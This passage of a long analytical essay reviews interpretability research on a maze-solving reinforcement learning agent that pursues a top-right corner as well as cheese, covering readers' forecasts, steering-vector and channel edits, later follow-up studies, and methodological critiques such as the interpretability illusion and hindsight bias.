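| Does the network plan toward a single learned goal? | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 80% | The team think not |
| Does it have several goals, active in different situations? | 15%, 20%, 40%, 60%, one "depends on your definition" | The team think so |
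| Is it something stranger than either? | 5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 99% | No agreed test |
| Can edits to at most 0.01% of activations redirect the mouse in 75% of mazes? | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | One activation often suffices, but the share of mazes is unknown |
| Can edits to at most 0.1% do so? | 10%, 20%, 20%, 60%, 62% | Eleven activations work better, but the share of mazes is unknown |
| Can an edit cut cheese-getting by 90% and mostly spare corner-going? | 50%, 66%, 70% | Probably |
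| Can brief retraining produce a pure cheese-seeker? | 0.001%, 30%, 80%, 85% | No result in the March post |

Mini and colleagues conclude in the March post that the network has not learned a single misgeneralizing goal, and add that recent predictors had expected this. Four of the five readers who answered did give a single goal a probability of 10% or less. But only one of those four thought the team's alternative, several goals, was most likely, while the other three favoured "something stranger". The fifth reader, who had studied an agent in another Procgen game, gave 80% to a single goal.

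The three options also lack a test for telling them apart. A mouse that heads for the cheese, the corner or an unexplained dead end could count as having several goals or as something stranger. If it is described with the fixed utility function that Grietzer and Turner considered in April, it would arguably belong under the first option instead.

The answers about redirecting the mouse are more informative. One activation is about 0.003% of the 32,768 at the edited layer, and eleven are about 0.03%. No reader put the chance of success by editing at most 0.01% of activations above 40%, so the effect of a single activation was not obvious in advance. Part of their doubt was about the demanding standard, which required the edit to work easily for a range of destinations in at least 75% of random mazes. One reader called this "way too high" and put the chance that it was impossible at 75%.

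The team did not report the result in that form. *Paper* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), which announced the formal paper, compared the edits only by their average success, which does not show in how many mazes an edit works. Another reader gave a 75% chance that the team could not reach a one-third success rate in sending the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. Turner later roughly guessed success rates of 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, which would make the forecast wrong about the first corner and right about the second.

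The question about suppressing cheese-seeking is closer to an experiment that the team ran, but it was about how often the mouse reaches the cheese and the corner, and the team measured only the mouse's first step at the fork. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of a first step toward the cheese by 96%. A reduction of that size would pass the 90% mark but miss the 99% mark, to which readers gave probabilities of 25%, 55% and 60%.

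Turner also excluded edits he considered trivial, such as replacing a layer's activations with those produced when the cheese is in the top-right corner of the same maze. The cheese vector may fall under this exclusion, since subtracting it at the starting square amounts to such a replacement. One reader objected to the exclusion, arguing that the interesting challenge was to find the smallest set of activations that one has to replace.

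One reader filled in an appendix about the distances that the team later used in its regressions. The reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was closer to the top-right square in a straight line, and this distance turned out to be the strongest predictor. The reader gave a 92% chance that the same would hold for distance counted in steps. That coefficient was positive when the team included all six distances, which contradicts the forecast if taken at face value, but the distances are so strongly correlated that its sign may mean little.

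The same reader gave only a 40% chance that the agent would be more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was near the training region, and thought it might even be less likely to. The team had expected nearness to help, based on shard theory, but found the opposite sign. If that sign is real, the reader's prediction was closer to the result, and the reader made it without using the theory.

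### Answers in the readers' own words

Before asking for probabilities, Turner asked readers to describe how the mouse would behave when the cheese lay outside the training region. Most expected it to head for the top right and to turn aside for cheese that was close enough. One suggested a threshold distance of about five squares. Another expected the mouse to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, but to go to the top-right region first in very large ones and look for the cheese from there.

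These descriptions capture the corner's influence, but they make cheese-seeking sound like the exception, when the network reached the cheese in most test mazes. One reader would have been surprised if the network reached more than 30% of the cheese placed in "the other two quadrants". The team did not publish the success rates by quadrant that would test this prediction.

Turner has said that he registered a similar forecast before he saw any of the agent's behaviour outside training. He expected the mouse to go to the top-right 5×5 squares and search for cheese there. A critic objected that it was hard to tell whether his theory was right because he had not defined terms such as "motivations". Turner replied that the theory was informal but people could still grade the forecast.

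That is fair about the forecast. Whether the theory deserves credit depends on what people would have forecast without it. Several readers reached much the same expectation by thinking about the training region and the convolutional layers. One reasoned that the simplest algorithm would be to go right in general and approach the cheese when near it.

Some answers to the open question described behavior that the later questions did not cover. One reader expected the mouse to wander when the cheese was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. Another thought it might get stuck at junctions, or settle somewhere between the cheese and the training region. Neither reader exactly described the dead end in seed 0, but both allowed for the mouse reaching neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner did not ask how often that would happen or where the mouse would stop instead.

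### How the wording favoured two goals

Readers who answered the numerical questions had to use the team's categories. The definition of a decision square already made the top right the alternative to the cheese, and Turner then asked whether the team would find a sub-policy for each. He had also told readers what earned reward and where the cheese was during training, and linked to the paper that describes the test behaviour. Answers of 60% to 85% therefore show that two goals seemed plausible to people who had heard of both, but not that anyone would have thought of the corner independently.

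Turner wrote under the March post that he had included some questions "so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found", and that the team did not have answers to all of them. But one question described the channel 55 edit almost exactly. Its example of an interpretable influence was a positive activation for where the agent is "trying" to go, which one could change to send the agent elsewhere.

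One reader asked whether early detection of the cheese would count as such an influence. The reader answered about 99% if it did, but 15% for the inputs to the network's final layers. This reader had already identified the ambiguity between detecting the cheese and pursuing it before the team published the edits that people later argued about.

Questions about what the team "will conclude" caused a separate problem. The reader who gave 99% to "something stranger" refused to answer two of them, writing "conclude what you want%" for both the question about two sub-policies and the question about whether retraining was more promising than editing. Another reader said they did not understand what "we will conclude" meant in the retraining question.

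The objection is a good one, because an answer mixes a belief about the network with a belief about the investigators. Suppose a reader thinks that the team would report two sub-policies with probability 0.9 if they exist and 0.5 if they do not. If p is the reader's probability that they exist, the correct answer to Turner's question is

0.9p + 0.5(1 − p).

An answer of 70% then corresponds to p = 0.5, so a reader who seems fairly confident may have no opinion about the network. When the team reports two sub-policies, p should rise only to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. A reader who thought the team would report two sub-policies whether or not the network had them should not change p.

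Turner used a similar rule for his second set of questions, which covered language models and was attached to the post on the top-right vector. The team would use its "qualitative judgment" to decide whether the method worked, whether it worked better in larger models and whether the edits could be combined.

Another commenter praised the team for recording predictions but asked whether they had also written down what they expected if each assumption was true and if it was false. Someone who knows only that a forecast failed can easily explain the failure away and keep the assumptions they like best. In the example above, the two expectations would be 0.9 and 0.5. If they were equal, the result would not be evidence for or against the assumption.

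This advice would have helped with the distance from the decision square to the training region, whose sign surprised the team. If they had written down beforehand what a positive sign would mean for shard theory, they would have had to count the result against the theory or explain why their earlier reasoning was wrong. The advice applies equally to successes, such as the straight-line effect.

### The test on fourteen other networks

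Turner could make a fairer forecast for the rest of the n×n series because he had deliberately avoided the results for those networks. In the post on the top-right vector, he reports that he gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector method would "visibly, obviously" work on at least 7 of the other 14. By this he meant that in mazes where a network goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector would substantially reduce the number of arrows pointing toward the cheese.

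Turner then loaded the other networks and reran the same analysis. The method worked clearly on 12 of the 14, well above his threshold of seven. The 1×1 network has no cheese-seeking for the edit to suppress, so the method worked there only vacuously. The result for the 2×2 network was ambiguous because that network rarely moves toward the cheese. He illustrated it with seed 16 because it does not go to the cheese in seed 0, his usual example. The 14×14 network gave a less clean result, and he suggested that a smaller coefficient might suit it better.

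This forecast is a more convincing safeguard than the others because Turner fixed a number, a threshold and a rough definition of success before he looked, though he still judged success by eye. He notes that some charts in his analysis file use stored data from the 5×5 network no matter which network is loaded, so rerunning the file would not repeat the measurement on 100 mazes. For each of the other networks, he shows pictures from one maze.

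The test is evidence that the method generalizes. The cheese vector is not peculiar to the first network the team loaded, so it is less likely that they picked a lucky example. But the fourteen networks are far from independent trials, because they share an architecture and a training procedure. An edit that works on the 5×5 network will probably work on most of the others or, if the first success was a fluke, on few of them.

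Another reason to expect success has little to do with goals. The edit largely hides the cheese, and this effect depends only on the arithmetic and the convolutional layers, which all fifteen networks share. If a mouse approaches the cheese because it detects it, hiding the cheese should remove many of the arrows that point there. By this reasoning, 80% for half of the networks was cautious, and Turner says he was a bit too pessimistic.

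He already knew that every network had earned its reward from cheese, and he knew the training region from n, so the test did not require him to identify an unknown goal. He looked for the effect of a vector built from the presence of cheese. The 1×1 network shows the limitation well. It is the clearest case of corner-seeking in the series, but the method reveals nothing about what draws the mouse to the corner.

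### The missing retrospective

Turner told readers that the team would post their own answers later, in a retrospective. In the March post, Mini and colleagues again promised to review their predictions. A commenter there asked how the project was connected to shard theory, and Turner said he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit the theory deserved. He thought that doing so would mean looking at his preregistered predictions and the reasoning behind them.

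The review seems never to have appeared. The copies of the two posts on Turner's website omit the promises, and none of the many later posts that link to the originals has a title suggesting such a review. The closest is "Definitive confirmation of shard theory", an April Fools' post from 2023.

The March post also omits some of the results that readers had forecast. Readers gave a 60% to 80% chance that a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of activations, would recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy halfway through the network. They also forecast how often the mouse's most likely move would be the one with the highest estimated future reward. Mini and colleagues mention work on both questions and say they are excited to release more, but they give no figures.

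Without the retrospective, outsiders know only the forecasts that Turner chose to mention after seeing the results. These include misses, such as the unexpected sign and his pessimism about the other networks. But outsiders can't tell how many forecasts the team members made, how many failed, or whether those who relied most on shard theory did better than the rest.

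## Later studies of the maze agent and of a game with several targets

Turner's team shared its tools, and other researchers used them to keep studying the network. They started out knowing even more than the original team did, because they had read about the corner, the cheese-tracking channels and both vectors. Their results are still useful because they studied other layers and, in one case, a game with several targets.

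### Direction channels in the last convolutional layer

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, the July 2023 study that found the "up" and "right" channels, was the first follow-up. It was a student's final project on ARENA, an AI alignment training programme. The student wanted to know why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The student took the corner as given, defining goal misgeneralization in this network as going there instead of to the cheese.

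The method again relied on a contrast pair, but this time the cheese stayed where it was and a wall moved. In one maze the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it has to go right. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes cannot represent that difference. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 differed most. The author summed its activations in each of eight pictures, which showed the two mazes and their rotated copies. The sum was about 36 in the two pictures where the path to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six.

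The author then collected 25×25 mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and this sum was above 30. The cheese was in the training region in 1,000 of them and elsewhere in the other 1,000.

| Upward path leads to | Mouse's most likely move | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Cheese | Not up | 0% | 4.4% |
| Corner | Up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
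| Corner | Not up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse goes up about 95% of the time even when the cheese is outside the training region, but in those cases it is usually heading for the corner. The author concludes that the final layers respond to a high value in channel 121 in the same way everywhere, but that the value is no longer a reliable guide to the cheese when the cheese is outside the training region. Distance, which the author did not control for, may explain part of the contrast, since decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

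The few exceptions occurred mostly when the upward path led to the cheese. The mouse then did not go up in 4.4 of 39.1 cases per hundred mazes, or about 11%, compared with fewer than 1% when the path led to the corner. Other parts of the network therefore seem to be more biased toward the corner than channel 121 is.

To check that channel 121 affects the mouse, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The edited mouse reached the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the unedited mouse. Only the edited mouse succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the unedited mouse in 3.5%, so chance cannot explain the gain. But the mouse starts at the bottom left, so weakening any tendency to move up should help it reach cheese at the bottom right. The test therefore shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse upward, but not that this push is related to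 the corner. The mazes were only 15×15, because the unedited mouse hardly ever reaches cheese in the bottom-right corner of the largest ones.

The author also zeroed 16 of the most important-looking channels at once in one of the original mazes. This changed the vector field a good deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The author doubts the test because zeroing some of these channels gives the later layers values they never normally receive. Channel 7, for example, normally ranges from about 20 to 55.

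In the study, the same channels direct the mouse to either the cheese or the corner, so the network has already combined its influences into directions by this late stage. The author's "wild guess" is that the channels become active for the path to the corner because the network first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and training ended before the old habit had gone. Testing copies of the network saved at different stages of training could check this.

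The author proposed that many components each push the agent toward a move and that the last layers add up these pushes. A commenter pointed out that this is essentially shard theory's picture. The author agreed, but said they had not had the theory in mind while writing. The author therefore arrived at the idea slightly more independently than the original team did, despite having read the team's posts. The idea is also very general, since the final layers of almost any network of this kind compute weighted sums of many earlier signals.

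### How far the cheese's influence reaches

In September 2024, a participant in an AI safety course by BlueDot Impact posted a study that started from shard theory. The author hypothesized that the cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around it, while the mouse has a general habit of moving up and to the right.

For the first test, the author removed all the inner walls and the cheese from a 15×15 maze. If the agent simply had the goal of reaching the top-right corner, the arrows of the vector field should have pointed there from everywhere. They did only near the edges and the other corners, and in the middle of the room they had no clear direction.

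The mouse's hesitation in the middle of an empty room is some evidence against a constant preference for moving up and right, because such a preference should show there too. But the network was never trained on empty rooms. The July 2023 author noticed that the maze generator always puts walls on squares whose two coordinates are both odd, about a quarter of the maze. The middle of an empty room lacks these walls, which were in every training picture, so the hesitation may be poor evidence of what attracts the mouse in an ordinary maze.

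The author next put cheese in the top-right corner, and the mouse became much more decisive about going there. With cheese in the other corners or near the centre, the arrows changed close to the cheese and hardly at all far away. The author took this as support for the original team's claim that straight-line distance to the cheese matters separately from the number of steps. But an empty room cannot show this, because without walls the two distances grow together. If the mouse is k squares from the cheese both horizontally and vertically, it is 2k steps away and about 1.4k squares away in a straight line.

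The rest of the study used probes to read facts from the network's activations. The author expected probes to detect the cheese easily in early layers and to fail in later ones when the cheese was too far away to influence the mouse. But they detected it perfectly in most layers, and with 90% accuracy even at the output that gives the move probabilities. The author had also limited each probe to the activations most correlated with the cheese's presence. Probes needed only one activation at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, compared with more than 100 at the output of the first residual block, a group of layers whose result is added to the group's input.

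That result depends on the maze being small. A 15×15 maze covers just under 10×10 positions in a channel, about the size of the patch that one object can affect at this layer. A single activation near the centre can therefore just about respond to cheese anywhere in the maze, but no single activation could do so in a 25×25 maze. The empty room also made the task easy, because nothing in the picture changed except the mouse and the cheese.

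The author also measured how much the activations in each layer change when the cheese appears. With the cheese at the bottom left, the author moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. Early layers changed by about the same amount wherever the mouse was. From the third block onward, the change depended on the distance, most strongly in the fully connected layer just before the outputs. The change had shrunk considerably once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The author used another set of probes to predict the distance between mouse and cheese. They did poorly in early layers, but at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, probes given 10,000 activations accounted for 98% of the variation in distance.

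The range of four squares was measured with cheese in the bottom left, as far as possible from the training region, so it should not be taken as the range of cheese-seeking in general. The regressions had already found that cheese far from the top right attracts the mouse least, and the same measurement with cheese near the top right might give a much longer range. The mouse's 71.4% success rate in ordinary test mazes also suggests that the influence often reaches further. The author acknowledges that all the test pictures were unlike those in training and that the probe results are only correlational. The probes show that the network has information about the cheese even when the mouse ignores it, but not how later layers use it.

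### Clustering without a chosen object

The two authors discussed so far chose an object or a direction and looked for activations associated with it. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also tried a method that does not require this choice. At each position in a layer, they treated the values of all the channels as one point in a space with one dimension per channel. They then grouped similar points and coloured the picture by group to see which parts of the maze the network treats alike.

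This worked well in the first layer, where the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners of walls. It failed at the layer with channel 55. One common method put a large part of the picture into a single group and each remaining position in its own group. Other methods produced groups that the researchers could not interpret.

The original team had found eleven channels at this layer that track the cheese, so the layer does encode the cheese's position. Clustering is badly suited to finding it, because one maze gives only 256 points in 128 dimensions, and the cheese accounts for few of them. Comparing many mazes with the cheese in different places would have been a fairer test. Still, the failure suggests that knowing which object to vary contributed a lot to the original discovery.

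Trim and Grayston also knew something about the agent beforehand. They write that they expected the network to prefer the top-right corner, and most of their behavioural tests concern that corner. One tested whether the mouse goes to the corner as a step toward reaching the cheese. If so, a mouse placed in the corner should head for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, toward the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This result counts against the idea, but it comes from only one maze.

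### One set of channels for four targets

The maze game has only one object to reach. A more recent master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examined an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. The student originally wanted to learn how an agent chooses between targets. He or she knew the list of targets, their order and the original team's results from the start.

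The network was a reduced version of the maze network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. The student ran the agent once through a T-shaped maze and, at every step, recorded the activations for four versions of the picture, each with a different target at the end of the same arm. The same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels. If each target had its own channels, different channels should have become active in the four versions. As the agent moved, the activation levels for the four targets rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers examined.

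Someone who searched this network as the original team searched theirs could easily mislabel its channels. Removing the blue key from the picture would change certain channels, which the analyst might then name "blue-key channels", not seeing the mistake until they tried the green key and found the same channels changing by a different amount. The maze game had only one kind of target, so nobody could have made that second comparison. Its results therefore can't show whether channel 55 is specific to cheese or marks whatever the agent is currently after.

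In the first layer of the Heist network, individual channels detect the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. Later layers merge these signals, so searching for one channel per object would work in the first layer but give misleading results after it.

If the level of activation encodes the target, changing the level should change where the agent goes. The student built a cross-shaped maze without locks, put one target in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The student had also tried steering vectors for particular targets, as in the maze work, and found them far less effective.

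The proposed explanation is that strongly negative values mark the places the agent still has to visit, and that they rise toward zero as it collects objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising all the values would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This fits the green key well but does not explain why lowering the values leads to the red key, which the agent normally collects last. The student is unsure why this happens. In the second layer, the red key instead required a small positive shift. The student found it hard to predict which number would produce which target.

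Setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross gave better evidence. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, and it avoided the zeroed arms even when the student shuffled the targets among them. This suggests that these activations mark places to go, regardless of what is there. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect.

The student warns that many of the other edits used unnatural values. Most successful edits to a single position in a single channel needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally computes. Such edits can work through connections that the network does not use when it chooses a target without intervention. The zeroing test avoids this problem because zero is within the normal range. The warning also applies to the maze agent, since the original team moved the mouse by setting one activation in channel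 55 to about nine times its usual value at the cheese. It applies less to their resampling tests, which copied activations from real mazes.

The student also trained sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's activations into a larger set of features in the hope that each will have one meaning. The features still responded to several targets, so the sharing does not seem to result only from having too few channels. But the thesis concerns one game and mostly one saved copy of one network. That network is much shallower than the maze network, so the number of targets may not be the only reason for the difference. Training the small network on the maze game would help to settle this.

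Retargeting has also proved difficult elsewhere. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes attempts to change the goals of a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Using probes to find and redirect the agent's intermediate goals had little success. Retraining a small subset of its parameters worked better, and showed which parameters determine the rewards it pursues.

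### The wager on a stronger algorithm

None of the work on the maze network settles whether its mixture of goals is typical or a symptom of weak training. A reader of the April 2023 statistical study argued that it was a symptom of weak training and proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment. The reader gave a 50% chance that an agent trained this way on the same mazes would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second.

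Turner did not think the original network was too weak. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to reach it. Ulisse Mini had also retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour.

Nobody appears to have run the DreamerV3 experiment. Its results would be hard to interpret, because DreamerV3 gives the agent a memory and a different architecture as well as a different way of learning.

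*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest to a test. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained new agents on a simplified maze game in which the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner. They varied the method of choosing training levels and the share α of those levels with the cheese elsewhere. In their theory, if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always heads for the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it is not, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce a corner-seeker whenever α ≤ ε.

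With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. The researchers also tried methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. A corner-seeker has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so these methods show it such levels more often. All of them produced cheese-seekers at α = 1%, and the most capable combination did so at every positive value tested, down to 0.001%. When no level separated cheese from corner, the methods worked only if they could create such levels themselves.

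The reader had predicted that a small change in training, such as letting the cheese appear on 25 random squares throughout the maze, would produce a pure cheese-seeker. Turner doubted that many small changes would do this, because the 15×15 network occasionally went to the corner, but thought this one had a good chance of bringing the agent closer. In the new experiments, placing the cheese away from the corner in a modest share of levels removed most of the problem, which supports part of what the reader believed.

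The wager kept the original training mazes, and for those the theory supports Turner's caution. Going up and right until the cheese is close already earns nearly full reward on them, so an algorithm that is better at maximizing reward would gain almost nothing by replacing this rule with pure cheese-seeking. DreamerV3 might still learn the simpler goal, but because of how it represents the maze rather than because of the reward.

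## How much the findings depended on knowing about the corner

Everyone who has studied this network's internals had heard about the corner before they started. Only some of the original team's results depended on that knowledge. In the table, "needed" means the team could not have taken the step as they did without the knowledge. "Helped" means the knowledge influenced them, but they could have taken the step anyway.

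| Step | Rewarded object | Training region | Test behaviour | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of network | Needed | Helped | Needed | Helped: a reason for the project |
| Decision square | Needed | Needed | Helped: suggested what to measure | Helped: suggested one distance |
| Cheese vector | Needed | Not used | Used only to measure the effect | Helped: a reason to try the edit |
| Channels | Needed | Not used | Used only to describe the results | Helped: supplied the name "subshards" |
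| Top-right vector | Not used | Helped: supplied the name | Needed | Helped: made a second goal likely |

The cheese results depend on knowing the reward, but this is a minor limitation. People who train a system know what they rewarded, so anyone who inspects it for them can know too.

Knowledge of the corner is harder to get. A developer has the training data, but the data contain many regularities, and the agent may have learned any of them. In the larger training mazes, the cheese was near the top right of the maze, far from where the mouse started, and above and to the right of that starting place. To find out which of these the agent learned, the developer has to watch it in new conditions or examine the network itself.

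Langosco and colleagues hypothesized corner-seeking before they had an agent to observe. They altered the maze generator so that an agent might learn to seek a place instead of the reward.

### The case for strong dependence

A sceptic could put the argument like this:

1. The investigators knew from the agent's behaviour that it often heads for the corner.
2. They used that knowledge to build their measure of the agent's choice and the contrast pair for the top-right vector.
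3. They did not search for other goals with equal effort.
4. Such a search would turn up signs of a corner goal whether or not the corner was the best description of what draws the mouse.
5. The work is therefore no evidence that anyone could name an unknown goal from a network's internals.

The team knew about the corner and used that knowledge to build the decision square and the top-right vector. But the calculation of the cheese vector and the search for cheese-tracking channels make no reference to the corner.

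The complaint about unequal effort is largely right. The team studied the cheese with a vector, a search through 128 channels, two resampling tests and several retargeting experiments. They have only the regressions and one vector for the corner, and no internal analysis of the dead end in seed 0. Turner looked for vectors for other features in January 2023, but he does not list the features he tried, so outsiders cannot judge how wide that search was.

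The same failed search weakens the claim that people who know what they want will always find something that fits. Lisa Thiergart also knew about the corner, and her earlier search for a top-right vector apparently failed too.

This affects how much of the sceptic's conclusion survives. Let T be the claim that an analyst who knows about the corner can find a trace of it inside the network, and let B be the claim that an analyst who has never heard of it could name it from the internals alone. If B is true, T must be true as well, so finding a trace changes the probability of B to

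P(B | T) = P(B) / P(T).

Someone who had given B a probability of 10% and T a probability of 50% should now give B 20%, while someone already certain of T should not change their estimate of B. The sceptic is therefore right to say "no evidence" only if informed analysts always find a trace, and the failed searches suggest that they do not. Still, the work supports B only weakly, because it rules out one obstacle without showing whether a blind search would succeed.

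The sceptic has a better case against the team's claims about shard theory. In a comment on the March post by Mini and colleagues, Turner wrote that the team had looked for shards and, he thought, found them. He also called the work strong evidence for the theory. To judge these claims, we have to ask what result would have counted as not finding shards.

One of the theory's claims is that a goal consists of smaller parts that one can manipulate separately. Turner's example was that editing channels 55 and 42 has different effects. If the effects had been the same, the team could have called the channels redundant copies within a single cheese shard. In the paper, Mini and colleagues do describe the network's goal representation as redundant. The theory could have accommodated either result, so neither could have counted much against it. The claim that the agent has more than one goal was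 also at little risk, since Turner had already seen videos of the mouse going to both the cheese and the corner.

### Discovery and justification

The usual reply to such arguments is that where a hypothesis came from doesn't affect whether it is true. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people test it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained the number of different compounds they could make from benzene.

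By this standard, the team's knowledge of the corner helped them decide what to look for, and their experiments should be judged by their results. The experiments could have failed, and some did. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the pull to the corner, and resampling gave a smaller contrast than Turner had expected. Other results were pleasant surprises, such as the two vectors working together. If the team had seen only what they expected, they would not have reported so many results that puzzled them.

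Turner also counted failed experiments against his idea in his written forecasts. In the March post, Mini and colleagues record that he lowered the probability he gave to the method working on Atari agents from 50% to 30% because a few other vectors had not worked in the maze. Five days later he raised it to 80%, citing results that the post does not include, so outsiders cannot check that change.

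The reply works only if the test does not depend on the expectation that produced the hypothesis. Peli Grietzer hypothesized that the cheese vector hides cheese at one location. His hypothesis passed such a test when the vector also worked in a second maze with cheese in the same location.

The decision square lacks this independence. Its regressions had a yes-or-no outcome, so they could not have revealed a third destination. The expectation that suggested the hypothesis also determined which results the test could produce, so the distinction between discovery and justification does not help here.

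### The interpretability illusion

Even if an independent test shows that an edit changes the network's behaviour as predicted, the network may not use the edited mechanism when nobody interferes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen and calls it an interpretability illusion.

They studied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as the maze team's resampling did. Researchers who work on language models often copy only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, meaning one weighted combination of many activations. If h is the original list of activations, h′ is the list from the other input and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

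h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third activation. They call the first activation causally disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

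Suppose an experimenter patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the disconnected and dormant activations. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first set, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for the input 5, although the patch didn't change the activation that normally carries the input. The difference in the first activation moved the second away from zero, so the second affected the output, which it otherwise never does.

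Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary". An automated search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they took out the part of the direction that could not affect the output, patching removed 13.5%. Patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8%.

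If the layer supplied this information, patching all of it should have worked too. The search also found an even more effective direction in this layer after the researchers had replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. A second direction, at a point where the model adds up the results of all its earlier layers, passed the checks that this layer failed, with figures of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. (Above 100%, the model on average scores the wrong name higher.) Patching can therefore find information that the model uses, but a change in the output is not enough to show that it has done so.

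Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the right direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

However, their calculation leaves the remainder shorter than 1, while the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to (0, 2/√5, 1/√5) makes the patch produce the full output of 5. The illusory direction leaves a remainder along the same line, so it also passes the check. The check cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output number, so the example supports neither side.

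Wu and colleagues' objection to the language-model result is stronger. The suspect patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally does the task with 91.6% accuracy. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model usually contribute to one signal, so a part that shifts about half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

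The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard the hidden paths as real features of a network that good methods should find. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network can be made to do. But finding out which goal guides an agent when nobody is editing it still requires separating the paths it uses from those it doesn't.

### Handles and descriptions in the maze agent

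Of the maze edits, the single-activation edit to channel 55 is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it inserts a value far above the channel's usual range.

When Grietzer set channel 55 to zero, the pull toward the cheese weakened slightly. The network therefore does use the channel, but the size of its normal contribution is uncertain. Makelov and colleagues point to research by Thomas McGrath and others on language models, in which backup parts became active when the experimenters removed another part. If the maze network has such backups, the small effect of removing channel 55 understates its usual role.

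Resampling is safer, although the network doesn't normally process a mixture of two mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector is even safer, because it largely reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese.

The top-right vector imitates a real picture in the same way, so its main weakness is the description attached to it. It may raise the priority of the corner, as Mini and colleagues suggest, create the appearance of an open corridor, or make the maze look large. The success of the edit cannot decide between these accounts. For any two descriptions H₁ and H₂ and a result E,

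P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

If both descriptions give the result a probability of 0.9, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds don't change. The edit may therefore be strong evidence against "the vector does nothing" without helping to choose among the other three descriptions. Anyone who already thought of the corner as a goal would naturally choose the first, and this choice is where knowledge of the agent's behaviour influences the findings most.

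### Hindsight bias

Critics of the maze work could be objecting to hindsight bias, confirmation bias, or choosing analyses after seeing the data. Showing each of these faults takes different evidence, and each has a different remedy.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. In one experiment, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and some were also told an outcome. They judged that outcome more likely than people who weren't told, even when it was false. They were mostly unaware of this influence, and they overestimated what others could have known without being told.

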